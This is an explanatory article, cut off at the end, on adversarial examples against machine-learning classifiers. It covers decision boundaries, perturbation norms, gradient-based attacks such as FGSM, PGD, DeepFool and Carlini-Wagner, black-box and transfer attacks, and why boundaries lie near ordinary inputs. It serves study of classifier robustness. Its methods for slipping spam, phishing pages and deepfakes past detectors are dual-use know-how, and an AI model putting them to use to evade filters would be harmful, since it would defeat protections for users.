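# Adversarial examples against classifiers and the ethics of misclassification near decision boundaries

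## Classifiers, decision boundaries and kinds of error

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Mail services use classifiers to filter spam, hospitals use them to help read scans, and video platforms use them to judge whether a clip suits young children. Every classifier makes mistakes. Some are accidental, but others happen because someone has studied the classifier and altered an input, often very slightly, so that it ends up in the wrong category. Computer scientists call such an altered input an adversarial example, and they have studied the problem since the early 2000s, much more intensively since 2013. Classification errors also raise ethical questions because they can lose someone a job offer or show a child a disturbing video.

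### From an email to a label

An email filter has all the main parts of a classifier. It first turns each message into a list of numbers, called features. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) describes an email by the words it contains, which is the usual choice. Suppose a filter counts only the words "free", "winner", "invoice" and "meeting". A message with "free" twice, "winner" once and neither of the others becomes (2, 1, 0, 0).

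The filter then turns the features into a score. The simplest way is to multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The designers choose the features and the categories, and a learning algorithm finds weights that work well on a large stock of messages that people have already labelled. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for "free", 2 for "winner", −1 for "invoice" and −1.5 for "meeting", and the filter subtracts a constant of 1 at the end. The message then has a total of 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. A standard formula, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−t), converts any total t into a score between 0 and 1, and a total of 4 gives 0.98. As Scantamburlo and colleagues point out, a score is not necessarily a probability in the strict sense, though informally it does little harm to read this one as a 98 per cent probability of spam.

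Finally, the filter flags every message whose score is at or above a threshold and delivers the rest. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in Google's machine learning course, gives the example of two emails with scores of 0.99 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter sends both to the spam folder; with a threshold of 0.95, it sends only the first. The second email's label changes even though its wording and score stay the same. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

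Each message corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The decision boundary is the set of points at which the filter's answer changes. In the toy filter, a threshold of 0.5 puts the boundary where the total is 0, and raising the threshold to 0.95 moves the boundary to a total of about 2.94.

The margin of a message is its distance from the nearest boundary, measured in the space of inputs rather than in units of score. For a filter that only multiplies and adds, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the exact formula |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, which is the size of the total divided by the length of the weight vector. That length is √9.5, or about 3.08, so with the threshold at 0.5 the message has a margin of 4/3.08, about 1.3. Word counts are whole numbers, so a real change has to be slightly bigger. Removing "winner" and one "free" and adding one "meeting"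 is enough to get this message into the inbox, even though its original score was 0.98.

### The four outcomes

A message is either spam or genuine, and the filter either flags it or delivers it. "Positive" in the names below means only that the filter flagged the message.

| | The message is spam | The message is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| **The filter flags it** | True positive: spam goes to the spam folder | False positive: a genuine email goes to the spam folder |
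| **The filter delivers it** | False negative: spam reaches the inbox | True negative: a genuine email reaches the inbox |

Raising the threshold can only reduce false positives and increase false negatives. The two errors seldom matter equally. For example, losing a valid email may well be worse than having to delete an unwanted one.

The number of errors of each kind also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that really belong to the unwanted category. The security company Kaspersky (2026) put spam at 44.99 per cent of the world's email traffic in 2025. The share varies with where it is measured. In the 2008 conference paper *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, Chang, Yih and McCann examined 2.67 million messages that volunteers on Microsoft's Hotmail service had received and labelled. The volunteers labelled 58.1 per cent of them spam, even though Hotmail had already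 deleted much of the most obvious spam.

The base rate affects what share of a filter's flags are mistakes. Suppose a filter catches 95 per cent of spam and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine mail. If 45 per cent of messages are spam, then out of 10,000 messages it flags 4,275 that are spam and 55 that are genuine, so just over 1 per cent of the spam folder is there by mistake. If only 0.01 per cent of messages are spam, a case that Google also raises, then a million messages contain 100 that are spam. The filter catches 95 of them but also flags about 10,000 genuine emails, so 99 per cent of the spam folder is there by mistake. The filter's error rates are the same in both cases, but spam is much rarer in the second, as dangerous videos usually are among the videos a filter checks.

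### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Engineers usually judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Clean accuracy predicts future accuracy only if future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. Spammers break this condition by changing their messages to get past the filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Classification* that nearly all data-mining methods assume the data doesn't depend on what the analyst does, and that this assumption is plainly false in spam detection, fraud detection and similar fields. An adaptive attacker is someone who changes their inputs in response to how the classifier behaves.

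Suppose the sender of the prize message adds the word "meeting" three times in small print at the bottom. The features become (2, 1, 0, 3), the total falls to −0.5 and the score falls to 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter sends the message to the inbox, where the recipient still sees an advertisement for a prize. This is an adversarial example in the full sense because somebody deliberately altered the input and the filter now gets it wrong, although its true category has not changed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe such alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case" and add that the classifier often gives its wrong answer with high confidence.

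"Small" needs a number. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that the attacker may make. In Zhao's formal definition, an adversarial example for an input x with true category y is a point x + δ such that the size of the change δ is at most ε and the classifier's answer is something other than y. Researchers mostly measure the size of δ in one of two ways, known as norms:

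- the largest change to any one value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|;
- the straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

The two norms can disagree about which of two changes is bigger. In a grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, each pixel has a value from 0 for black to 1 for white. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 if we measure the largest change to any pixel, and 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 if we measure straight-line distance. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1 by both measures. Brightening the whole picture is therefore the smaller change by the first measure but the larger by the second, so a value of ε is meaningful only if the norm is specified. Neither norm suits email well, and *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) suggests limiting the number of words a spammer may change, so that the message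 keeps its meaning.

The formal definition assumes that the altered input still belongs to category y. This is safe when the budget is tiny but may not be when it is larger, as an experiment by Biggio and colleagues shows. They altered a handwritten 3 until a simple classifier labelled it a 7. When the classifier's score alone guided the changes, the result only weakly resembled a 7. When they also rewarded likeness to real 7s, the result was something between the two digits. A person might hesitate over that image, so it is no longer obvious that the classifier is wrong. Choosing ε therefore means claiming that people would give the same label to everything within the budget.

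A sensible attacker changes a message as much as the attack budget allows, pushing it as far as possible into the region the classifier labels genuine. If the message barely crosses the boundary, the designer can catch it by adjusting the threshold slightly. In *Wild Patterns*, their history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) call the idea that attackers make the smallest change that works the main misconception about such attacks.

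Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. It cannot be higher than clean accuracy, because leaving the input unchanged is always within the budget. The measured figure can easily overstate the classifier's robustness, because a stronger, untested attack may exist.

### Why an item lands on the wrong side

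An email may end up in the wrong folder because people disagree about where it belongs, because of ordinary noise, or because someone put it there on purpose.

Recipients often disagree about whether a message is spam. In *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, a 2007 conference paper, Yih, McCann and Kołcz gave the name gray mail to messages that could reasonably be called either spam or good, such as newsletters and advertisements from shops the recipient has used. They cite an estimate that two-thirds of users want unsolicited commercial email from companies they have dealt with, while one-third regard it as spam. Chang and colleagues measured the disagreement by comparing the labels that different people gave to near-identical messages. Gray mail made up at least 8.1 per cent of all messages when they counted only mailings that between 20 and 80 per cent of recipients called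 spam, and 21.2 per cent when they counted any disagreement. When recipients disagree, a filter that gives every copy of a mailing the same label will be wrong for some of them. If 3 of 20 recipients call a mailing spam, the filter makes the fewest errors, three, by delivering all 20 copies. Even a perfect filter of this kind would have misclassified 1.54 per cent of the Hotmail messages.

Noise is any change that nobody made to fool the classifier, such as a typing mistake, a blurred photograph or an unlucky choice of words. For example, a colleague might write, "you are the winner of the raffle, come and get your free tickets". The toy filter gives this email a score of 0.92 and, if the threshold is 0.5, sends it to the spam folder, although no one disputes that it is genuine.

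Deliberate changes differ from random noise more in direction than in size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on pictures of handwritten digits. With random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, accuracy was still 51 per cent, but changes computed to mislead the classifier, about one-sixteenth as large, reduced it to zero. Accuracy under random noise is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is safe against an attacker. Attackers can also succeed without computing their changes. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had simply cropped, masked or blurred images.

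The score alone does not show which of these has happened, and finding out whether people disagree about a category requires asking them. Yih and colleagues tested whether scores close to 0.5 identify gray mail and found them a poor guide on 418 messages they had sorted by hand. They suggest that an uncertain score may instead indicate spam that is fooling the filter. Comparing the labels that different recipients gave to the same mailing worked better over most of the range.

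These cases raise different ethical questions. For the disputed newsletter, the issue is whose judgement the label should follow, which a more accurate filter does not settle. Chang and colleagues thought majority rule unfair to the minority and proposed adjusting the threshold to each user. The filter was wrong about the colleague's raffle-ticket email, so the questions are how much care the designer owed, which kind of error the designer chose to risk, and whether the email can be recovered. The sender of the padded prize message also did wrong, but that does not excuse the designer, who could have foreseen the trick. A stricter filter, however, may hurt honest senders who write like spammers. The cases can overlap, since the sender of a disputed newsletter can pad it too. Some senders also adapt to a filter without attacking it, such as a charity that rewords a wrongly flagged appeal to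 correct the mistake.

### A short history

NIST traces the idea of evasion to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but the subject took shape through research on spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Many researchers hoped, wrongly, that nonlinear classifiers would hold out better. As late as 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that the most aggressive attack they could think of got only 0.025 per cent of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Biggio and Roli explain that the attack was good enough for linear classifiers but too simple for this one, so its failure was little evidence of how a better attack would do.

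The same year, Biggio and colleagues developed a better attack, which used the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, to decide what to alter. They got malicious PDF files past linear classifiers, nonlinear ones and small neural networks, though the neural networks were fooled mainly when the altered files also imitated legitimate ones. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to fool the linear classifier. Szegedy and colleagues reached a similar method independently while studying what neural networks for image recognition had learned. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. The changes they found were almost invisible, although according to Biggio and Roli the group had expected the objects or the background to change visibly. The group found such changes for every network and every image it tried, and named the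 altered images adversarial examples. Many of these images also fooled networks they had not been designed for, including networks trained on entirely different pictures.

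## How a small change moves an input across the boundary

To get the prize message past the toy filter, the sender had to change several of the words that the filter counts. An attacker has more ways to change a picture, because it consists of thousands of numbers, and changing all of them very slightly can affect the classifier's output as much as changing a few of them a lot. The arithmetic is simplest for a classifier that only multiplies and adds. Most of it also applies to neural networks, if the attacker rechecks the direction of the change after every short step.

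### The distance to a linear boundary

A linear classifier such as the toy filter calculates the total w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, x is the input and b is the constant. For simplicity, the score here is this total, without conversion to a number between 0 and 1, and the boundary is at 0.

If an attacker adds a change δ to the input x, the new score is w·(x + δ) + b, which equals (w·x + b) + w·δ. The change therefore shifts the score by w·δ, and the input reaches the boundary when this shift cancels the original score. The smallest change that does this depends on how the attacker measures size.

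With straight-line distance, a change of length d shifts the score by d‖w‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the change and the list of weights, w. The shift is largest, d‖w‖, when the two are parallel. Setting d‖w‖ equal to the size of the score gives the shortest distance to the boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, which is the margin formula from the email example. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also gives the change itself, −(w·x + b)w / ‖w‖², which alters each value in proportion to its weight.

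An attacker who limits only the largest change to any one value has no reason to leave any value unchanged. Changing value i by ε, with the right sign, moves the score by ε|wᵢ| toward the boundary. Changing every value this way moves the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), so the smallest ε that reaches the boundary is |w·x + b| / Σ|wᵢ|, the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

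A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, the absolute weights add up to 30.72. If the score is 0.5 above the boundary, the attacker then needs to change each value by 0.5/30.72, or about 0.016. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, and 0.016 is just over 4 steps, so in practice the attacker would move about 460 values by 5 steps and the rest by 4. Values already at 0 or 1 can move only one way, so a picture with a lot of pure black or white needs a somewhat larger change elsewhere.

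Nearly all of the shift in the score comes from choosing the signs well. If the attacker chose them at random, each value would push the score up or down by 0.00016, and most of these pushes would cancel out. The sum of n random pushes typically grows only with √n, which is about 55 here, so the score would shift by about 0.009, less than 2 per cent of what the attacker needs. To shift the score by 0.5 with random signs, each value would have to change by about 0.9, nearly the whole range from darkest to brightest. With well-chosen signs, the shift grows in proportion to n, and Goodfellow and colleagues write it as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. When there are fewer values, each must therefore change more, and an input with only ten such values would need a change of 5 in each, five times the range available.

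The same group tried the attack on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate to 99 per cent. People can still read digits altered this much, and the added pattern looks to them unrelated to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

### From weights to gradients

A neural network passes the input through several layers, and the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others. For a small enough change, however, most networks behave almost like a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights.

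To train a network, engineers define a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct category a low score. The usual choice is minus the logarithm of that score, so a score of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02 and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and the training program adjusts the weights to lower it. Backpropagation can also calculate how a small change in each input value would affect the loss, so an attacker can keep the weights fixed and adjust the input to raise the loss.

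The gradient-sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient, which has one number for each input value. The method uses a picture, its label, the gradient and a limit ε on the change to each value. It produces one altered picture in which nearly every value has moved up or down by ε, and the attacker still has to check whether the network misclassifies it. On a linear classifier, no other change within the same limit raises the loss more. The method often works on neural networks too. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer that GoogLeNet, a large image-recognition network, gave for one photograph by altering the values by about one brightness step. Another network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the handwritten digits they altered with ε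 = 0.25, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6 per cent.

The method's weakness is that the gradient describes the loss only very near the original picture. Partway through the step, brightening a certain pixel may start to lower the loss instead of raising it. Many networks consist of a vast number of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined which pieces a straight path from a picture crosses. The original and the altered picture lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. So no single linear formula describes the whole step, which is also evidence against a popular explanation of why margins are so small.

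A single step can therefore miss many pictures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a widely used network, ResNet-50, with 1,000 photographs and a budget of 16 brightness levels. One large step fooled it on 49.2 per cent of them, but ten small steps within the same budget fooled it on 99.6 per cent. On some sets of pictures, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not get the one-step method to fool a network every time, even with a very large budget, ε.

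### Repeated steps within a budget

The projected-gradient method recalculates the gradient after every small step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than the budget, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.40, the budget is 0.03 and the step size is 0.01. Three upward steps take the pixel to 0.43. A fourth would take it to 0.44, so the projection returns it to 0.43. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel can come down again, which a single large step does not allow. When the budget limits straight-line distance, the projection instead shrinks the whole change to fit.

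In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start the search from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can repeat it from many such points. The method needs a step size, a number of steps and a number of starts, in addition to the gradient-sign method's inputs. It returns the most damaging picture it finds within the budget. It is also slower, since ten steps from each of 20 starts require 200 gradients, while the gradient-sign method requires one.

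A search that always climbs can get stuck on a low peak when a much higher one exists elsewhere. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues took a few pictures of digits and everyday objects and started the search from 100,000 random points around each. For each picture, the search ended on many peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. The group conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that the search would miss. The search can also fail when the gradient is zero or useless, as it is for classifiers that copy the label of the most similar stored example.

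### Searching for the smallest change

An attacker or a tester can search for the smallest change that moves an input across the boundary, instead of setting a budget and asking how much damage is possible within it. The search takes a picture and a network, and returns an adversarial example and its distance from the original. That distance is only an estimate of the margin, because finding the exact minimum is infeasible for deep networks, as Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) note in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*.

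Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for a picture x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

distance(x, x′) + c · g(x′).

The function g measures how far the score of the attacker's target category falls below the highest score, and it is zero once the target has caught up. The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the boundary relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small, the search never reaches the boundary, and if it is too large, the search crosses the boundary with a larger change than necessary. The program therefore tries a range of values and keeps the successful example closest to the original input. The details of the search can greatly affect the success rate. Defensive distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but Carlini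 and Wagner found an adversarial example for every picture they tried against it.

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, does not need the constant. It treats the network as linear at the current point, uses the distance formula to jump to where the boundary would then be, and repeats. For example, suppose the input is a single number x and the score is x² − 1, which has a boundary at x = 1. At a starting point of x = 3, the score is 8 and its slope is 6, so the first jump is 8/6 and lands at 1.67. The next two jumps land at 1.13 and 1.01. The search approaches the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool enlarges the total change by 2 per cent at the end to get across. With more than two categories, it divides each rival category's shortfall by the length of the corresponding gradient and moves toward the rival with the smallest result. The nearest boundary may not belong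 to the runner-up. A rival that is 2 points behind but catches up at 4 points per unit of distance is 0.5 units away, while a rival that is 1 point behind and catches up at 1 point per unit is 1 unit away.

To fool GoogLeNet, DeepFool needed an average change of 0.19 per cent of the picture's Euclidean norm, compared with 4.7 per cent for the gradient-sign method, but it took 800 milliseconds instead of 80. The comparison favours DeepFool because the gradient-sign method is designed to limit the largest change to any single value, not the Euclidean norm of the whole change. The researchers also used the same size of change for every picture with that method, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of them, so the easy pictures were changed far more than necessary.

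Neither DeepFool nor Carlini and Wagner's method is guaranteed to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the changes found by Carlini and Wagner's method with the true minimum. They used a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units, small enough for a verification program to prove that no closer adversarial example existed. They took ten digits and tried to turn each into the nine others. In the 38 of 90 cases where the program finished, the method had found changes of 0.042 per pixel on average, while the proven minimum averaged 0.038. But in many individual cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent smaller, because the method had started in the wrong direction and stopped at a local minimum.

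Restarting an attack from a different point is an obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Carlini and colleagues found that random first steps made little difference on their tiny network. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), whose attack improves on DeepFool, reports that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against networks trained to resist attack. Either way, as Carlini and Wagner point out, an attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary; a lower bound requires a proof.

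### The attacker's aim and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. The two are the same for a spam filter with two categories, but they differ for a classifier of road signs, since an attacker may want it to read a stop sign as a no-parking sign. To turn the gradient-sign method into a targeted attack, the attacker calculates the loss for the desired wrong label and steps in the direction that lowers it. Targeted attacks need larger changes on average, because the nearest boundary usually leads to some other category. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for the easiest target, the hardest target and one chosen at random.

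All the methods so far assume that the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can calculate gradients. Many real classifiers run on a company's servers and return only an answer. If the answer includes scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by raising each value a little and noting how the score changes. For the picture with 3,072 values, one gradient takes 3,073 queries, and ten steps take more than 30,000. Other searches don't use gradients. The textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* describes how Su, Vargas and Sakurai fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel. Their program starts with, for example, 400 candidate changes, each specifying a position and a colour, and combines them into new ones until one succeeds.

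An attacker who sees only the classifier's labels can still locate a decision boundary. Given one picture labeled a dog and another labeled a cat, the attacker can blend the two equally and ask for the label of the result. The answer shows which half of the line between the pictures contains a boundary. Repeating the step on that half narrows the range further, and ten queries locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length. The attacker can then look for crossings closer to the original picture.

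Another approach is to build a substitute for the target classifier. As *Adversarial Examples* explains, Papernot and colleagues began with a few pictures of the kind the target classifies, used the target to label them, and trained their own network on the labels. They then generated new pictures whose labels would be most informative, used the target to label those too, and repeated the process several times. The substitute can be less accurate than the target as long as its boundaries lie in roughly the same places. The group attacked the substitute with the gradient-sign method and sent the resulting pictures to the target. Classifiers from several commercial cloud services misclassified up to 84 per cent of these pictures. The approach works even if the target is a decision tree, which has no gradient.

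### Why an example made for one model fools another

The linear example also shows how a change made for one classifier can work against another. A second classifier might also have 3,072 weights of plus or minus 0.01 and score the picture 0.5 above its boundary, with 75 per cent of its weights matching the first classifier's in sign. The change made for the first classifier would then push the second one's score down for three-quarters of the values and up for the rest, so the score would fall by 0.25 instead of 0.5. Doubling the change to about 8 brightness steps would carry the picture across both boundaries. If only half the signs matched, as they would by chance, the change would have almost no effect on the second classifier.

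Models trained for the same task give the same wrong answers to adversarial examples more often than chance would predict. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this happens because learning algorithms that generalise well arrive at similar weights from different samples of the same data. They tested this by making adversarial digits for a neural network and giving them to two simpler classifiers. When the network and a linear classifier both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time. The figure was 54.3 per cent for the other classifier, which behaves much less linearly. The group accepted that shared linear behaviour explains only part of the effect.

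According to measurements in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), the boundaries of two models are on average closer to each other than to the data, so a change big enough to cross one will often cross the other. Two models that classify digits also shared adversarial examples across 25 independent directions, which makes it easier for an attacker to find a direction that works on both. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) mentions another explanation for why the same change can fool different models, which is that they rely on the same fragile patterns in the data.

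The attack that works best on the substitute may be a poor choice against the target. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 to make adversarial photographs, then tested them on other networks, including ViT, a transformer with a very different design. The table gives the percentage of altered photographs that each network misclassified, including any it would have misclassified without the alteration.

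| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 |
| Random transformations (OPS) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 |

Ten plain steps fool ResNet-50 almost every time but fool every other network in the table less often than a single step does. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting, because the search exploits peculiarities of ResNet-50 that the other networks lack. Momentum reduces the problem by adding part of the previous gradients to each new one, so the search direction varies less from step to step. MEF looks for a region where the loss is high all around the altered picture, so that a small difference between two models' boundaries matters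 less. OPS uses gradients from many randomly altered versions of the picture, so the final change cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

Targeted attacks transfer less well, because the attacked model has to make the same specific mistake as the model used to build the attack. DeCoWA, a method that distorts the picture while computing its gradients, made VGG-16 misclassify 98.7 per cent of photographs when any wrong answer counted. It succeeded on 20.7 per cent when a specific wrong answer was required, despite using 300 steps instead of ten.

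The choice of substitute also matters. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that simpler substitutes usually work better for the attacker, since their loss has fewer accidental peaks, and that the outcome also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how closely the two models' gradients align. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) links transfer to similar gradients and to smoothness. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that networks trained to withstand adversarial examples make better substitutes than ordinary ones, because changes that fool them affect broader and more meaningful parts of the picture. Publishing such a network therefore also gives attackers a useful tool.

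Transfer can still be weak. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of deepfakes, pictures of people generated or manipulated with AI. They altered 2,000 fakes by up to 8 brightness steps per value, half the budget of Wang and colleagues, to make the detectors accept them as authentic. They used a standard suite of attacks and a separate attack designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise. Both succeeded almost every time against detectors to which they had full access. Against the other detectors, the suite succeeded 7.2 per cent of the time on average and the separate attack 19.5 per cent. Sharing a network design raised the suite's success rate by 22 percentage points. Sharing the same initial training mattered most for the separate attack, raising its success rate by 21 points.

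These averages describe an attacker who picks one substitute blindly and tries once. Mamede and colleagues also counted how many fakes got past a detector in at least one altered version. They excluded substitutes that shared the detector's design or were trained on all the fakes the detector had learned from, which left 60 to 80 versions of each picture. On average, 64.5 per cent of the fakes that a detector had originally caught got past it in at least one of these versions. An attacker who cannot see the detector's answers would not know which version to use, but could find out on a website that lets people upload a rejected picture again in a slightly different form.

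## Why boundaries lie close to ordinary inputs

A small change can fool a network only if a decision boundary lies close to the original input. In most image classifiers, boundaries lie close even to clear pictures that the network classifies correctly and with great confidence. Researchers still disagree about why. Some attribute this to the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, others to the way training places the boundary, and others to patterns in the data that predict the category but that people do not notice.

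### Confident scores and small margins

An input with a score of 0.99 can still lie close to the boundary, because a score does not measure distance. An attacker therefore does not need a doubtful case. The prize message had a total of 4, a score of 0.98 and a margin of about 1.3. If the designer doubled every weight and the constant, the total would rise to 8 and the score to 0.9997, but the boundary and the margin would stay the same.

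In a neural network, the margin also depends on how steeply the total changes near the input. Dividing the total by this slope gives a rough estimate of the margin. An input with a total of 4 and a slope of 40 per unit of distance has a score of 0.98 but lies only about 0.1 units from the boundary. An input with a total of 0.4 and a slope of 0.4 has a score of 0.60 but lies about 1 unit away.

The same mismatch occurs in real networks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that ordinary networks are often at least 95 per cent confident on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten categories. One such network classified 94.78 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 brightness steps. Networks trained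 to resist attacks were only 60 to 70 per cent confident when they were right. An attacker can turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one, so sending low-confidence cases to human reviewers is a weak defence.

Paiton and colleagues measured the distances directly, using 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their networks classified correctly. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.25 to 51.43 per cent when they allowed changes with a straight-line length of 0.1, and to 1.91 per cent at a length of 0.25. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, alters each value by little more than one brightness step.

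Paiton and colleagues also tested an earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets that ordinary test inputs almost never hit. After finding the shortest change that fooled the network on a picture, they looked for the shortest one at right angles to it, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. Even in the tenth direction, a change of length 0.5 was enough to fool the ordinary network on every picture. The boundary was usually close in random directions between these 50 as well, which is strong evidence against isolated pockets. However, the search covered only 50 of 3,072 possible directions, and for the ordinary network the group had to leave out up to 60 per cent of the random directions because they led to impossible pixel values.

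### Many small effects adding up

Goodfellow and colleagues start with linear classifiers, in which thousands of tiny, well-chosen changes to the input add up to a large change in the score. They compare this to steganography, or hiding messages in pictures, because the classifier responds only to the signal that lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the picture are much stronger. Earlier explanations based on the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks did not explain why much simpler classifiers were vulnerable too.

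High dimension alone can put a boundary nearby. If a linear classifier in d dimensions has random weights and no constant, the distance from an input to the boundary is typically about 1/√d of the input's length. That is 1.8 per cent for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.26 per cent for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. The true category might also change at that boundary, in which case crossing it is not an error. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a linear classifier has an adversarial example near an input if the input is farther from the true boundary than from the classifier's. One can also exist when the input is closer to the true boundary, if the two boundaries run in very different directions.

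Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for convolutional networks, which apply the same sets of weights at every position in a picture. For any fixed input whose values are at most 1 in size, at least 95 per cent of random draws of the weights give a network whose answer flips after a single gradient step of bounded length. If most of the input's values are not close to zero, this step is again 1/√d of the input's length, up to a constant factor.

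In the proof, the network's output for the input is, with high probability, at most some constant a, and the gradient there has a length of at least C. The gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C, so the slope stays at least 2C/3 over that distance. Following the gradient that far therefore moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign.

The theorem covers networks with two categories, a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, which rules out the widely used ReLU. No layer may be much wider than the one before it, and every layer must have a minimum width that grows slowly with the size of the picture. The most important condition is that the weights are random, as they are before training. The theorem therefore proves that boundaries can lie close to inputs before a network has learned anything from data, but not that they stay close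 after training.

There is more evidence against the narrower claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) offers some experimental support for it but notes that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable. If networks were linear within the attacker's budget, an attack that takes ten small steps would do no better than one that takes a single large step, but it does much better. Paiton and colleagues also found that networks trained on adversarial examples, which were more robust, had flatter boundaries near test pictures than ordinary networks did. Dimension can still matter, because small effects can add up along a curved path too.

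### Boundaries tilted relative to the data

A network can classify new pictures well and yet fail on near-copies of them, which seems paradoxical. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue that real pictures fill only a thin slice of the space of possible pictures, so a boundary can pass very close to the slice without putting any real picture on the wrong side.

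Suppose each input has two values. The first is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the second varies only between −0.005 and 0.005 and has nothing to do with the animal. A classifier that uses only the first value has a margin of 1. A classifier that adds 100 times the second value to the first is also right about every animal, because the extra term is never larger than 0.5. But the extra term tilts its boundary much closer to the data. For a typical input, changing the second value by about 0.01 is enough to cancel the first, so the margin is only about 0.01.

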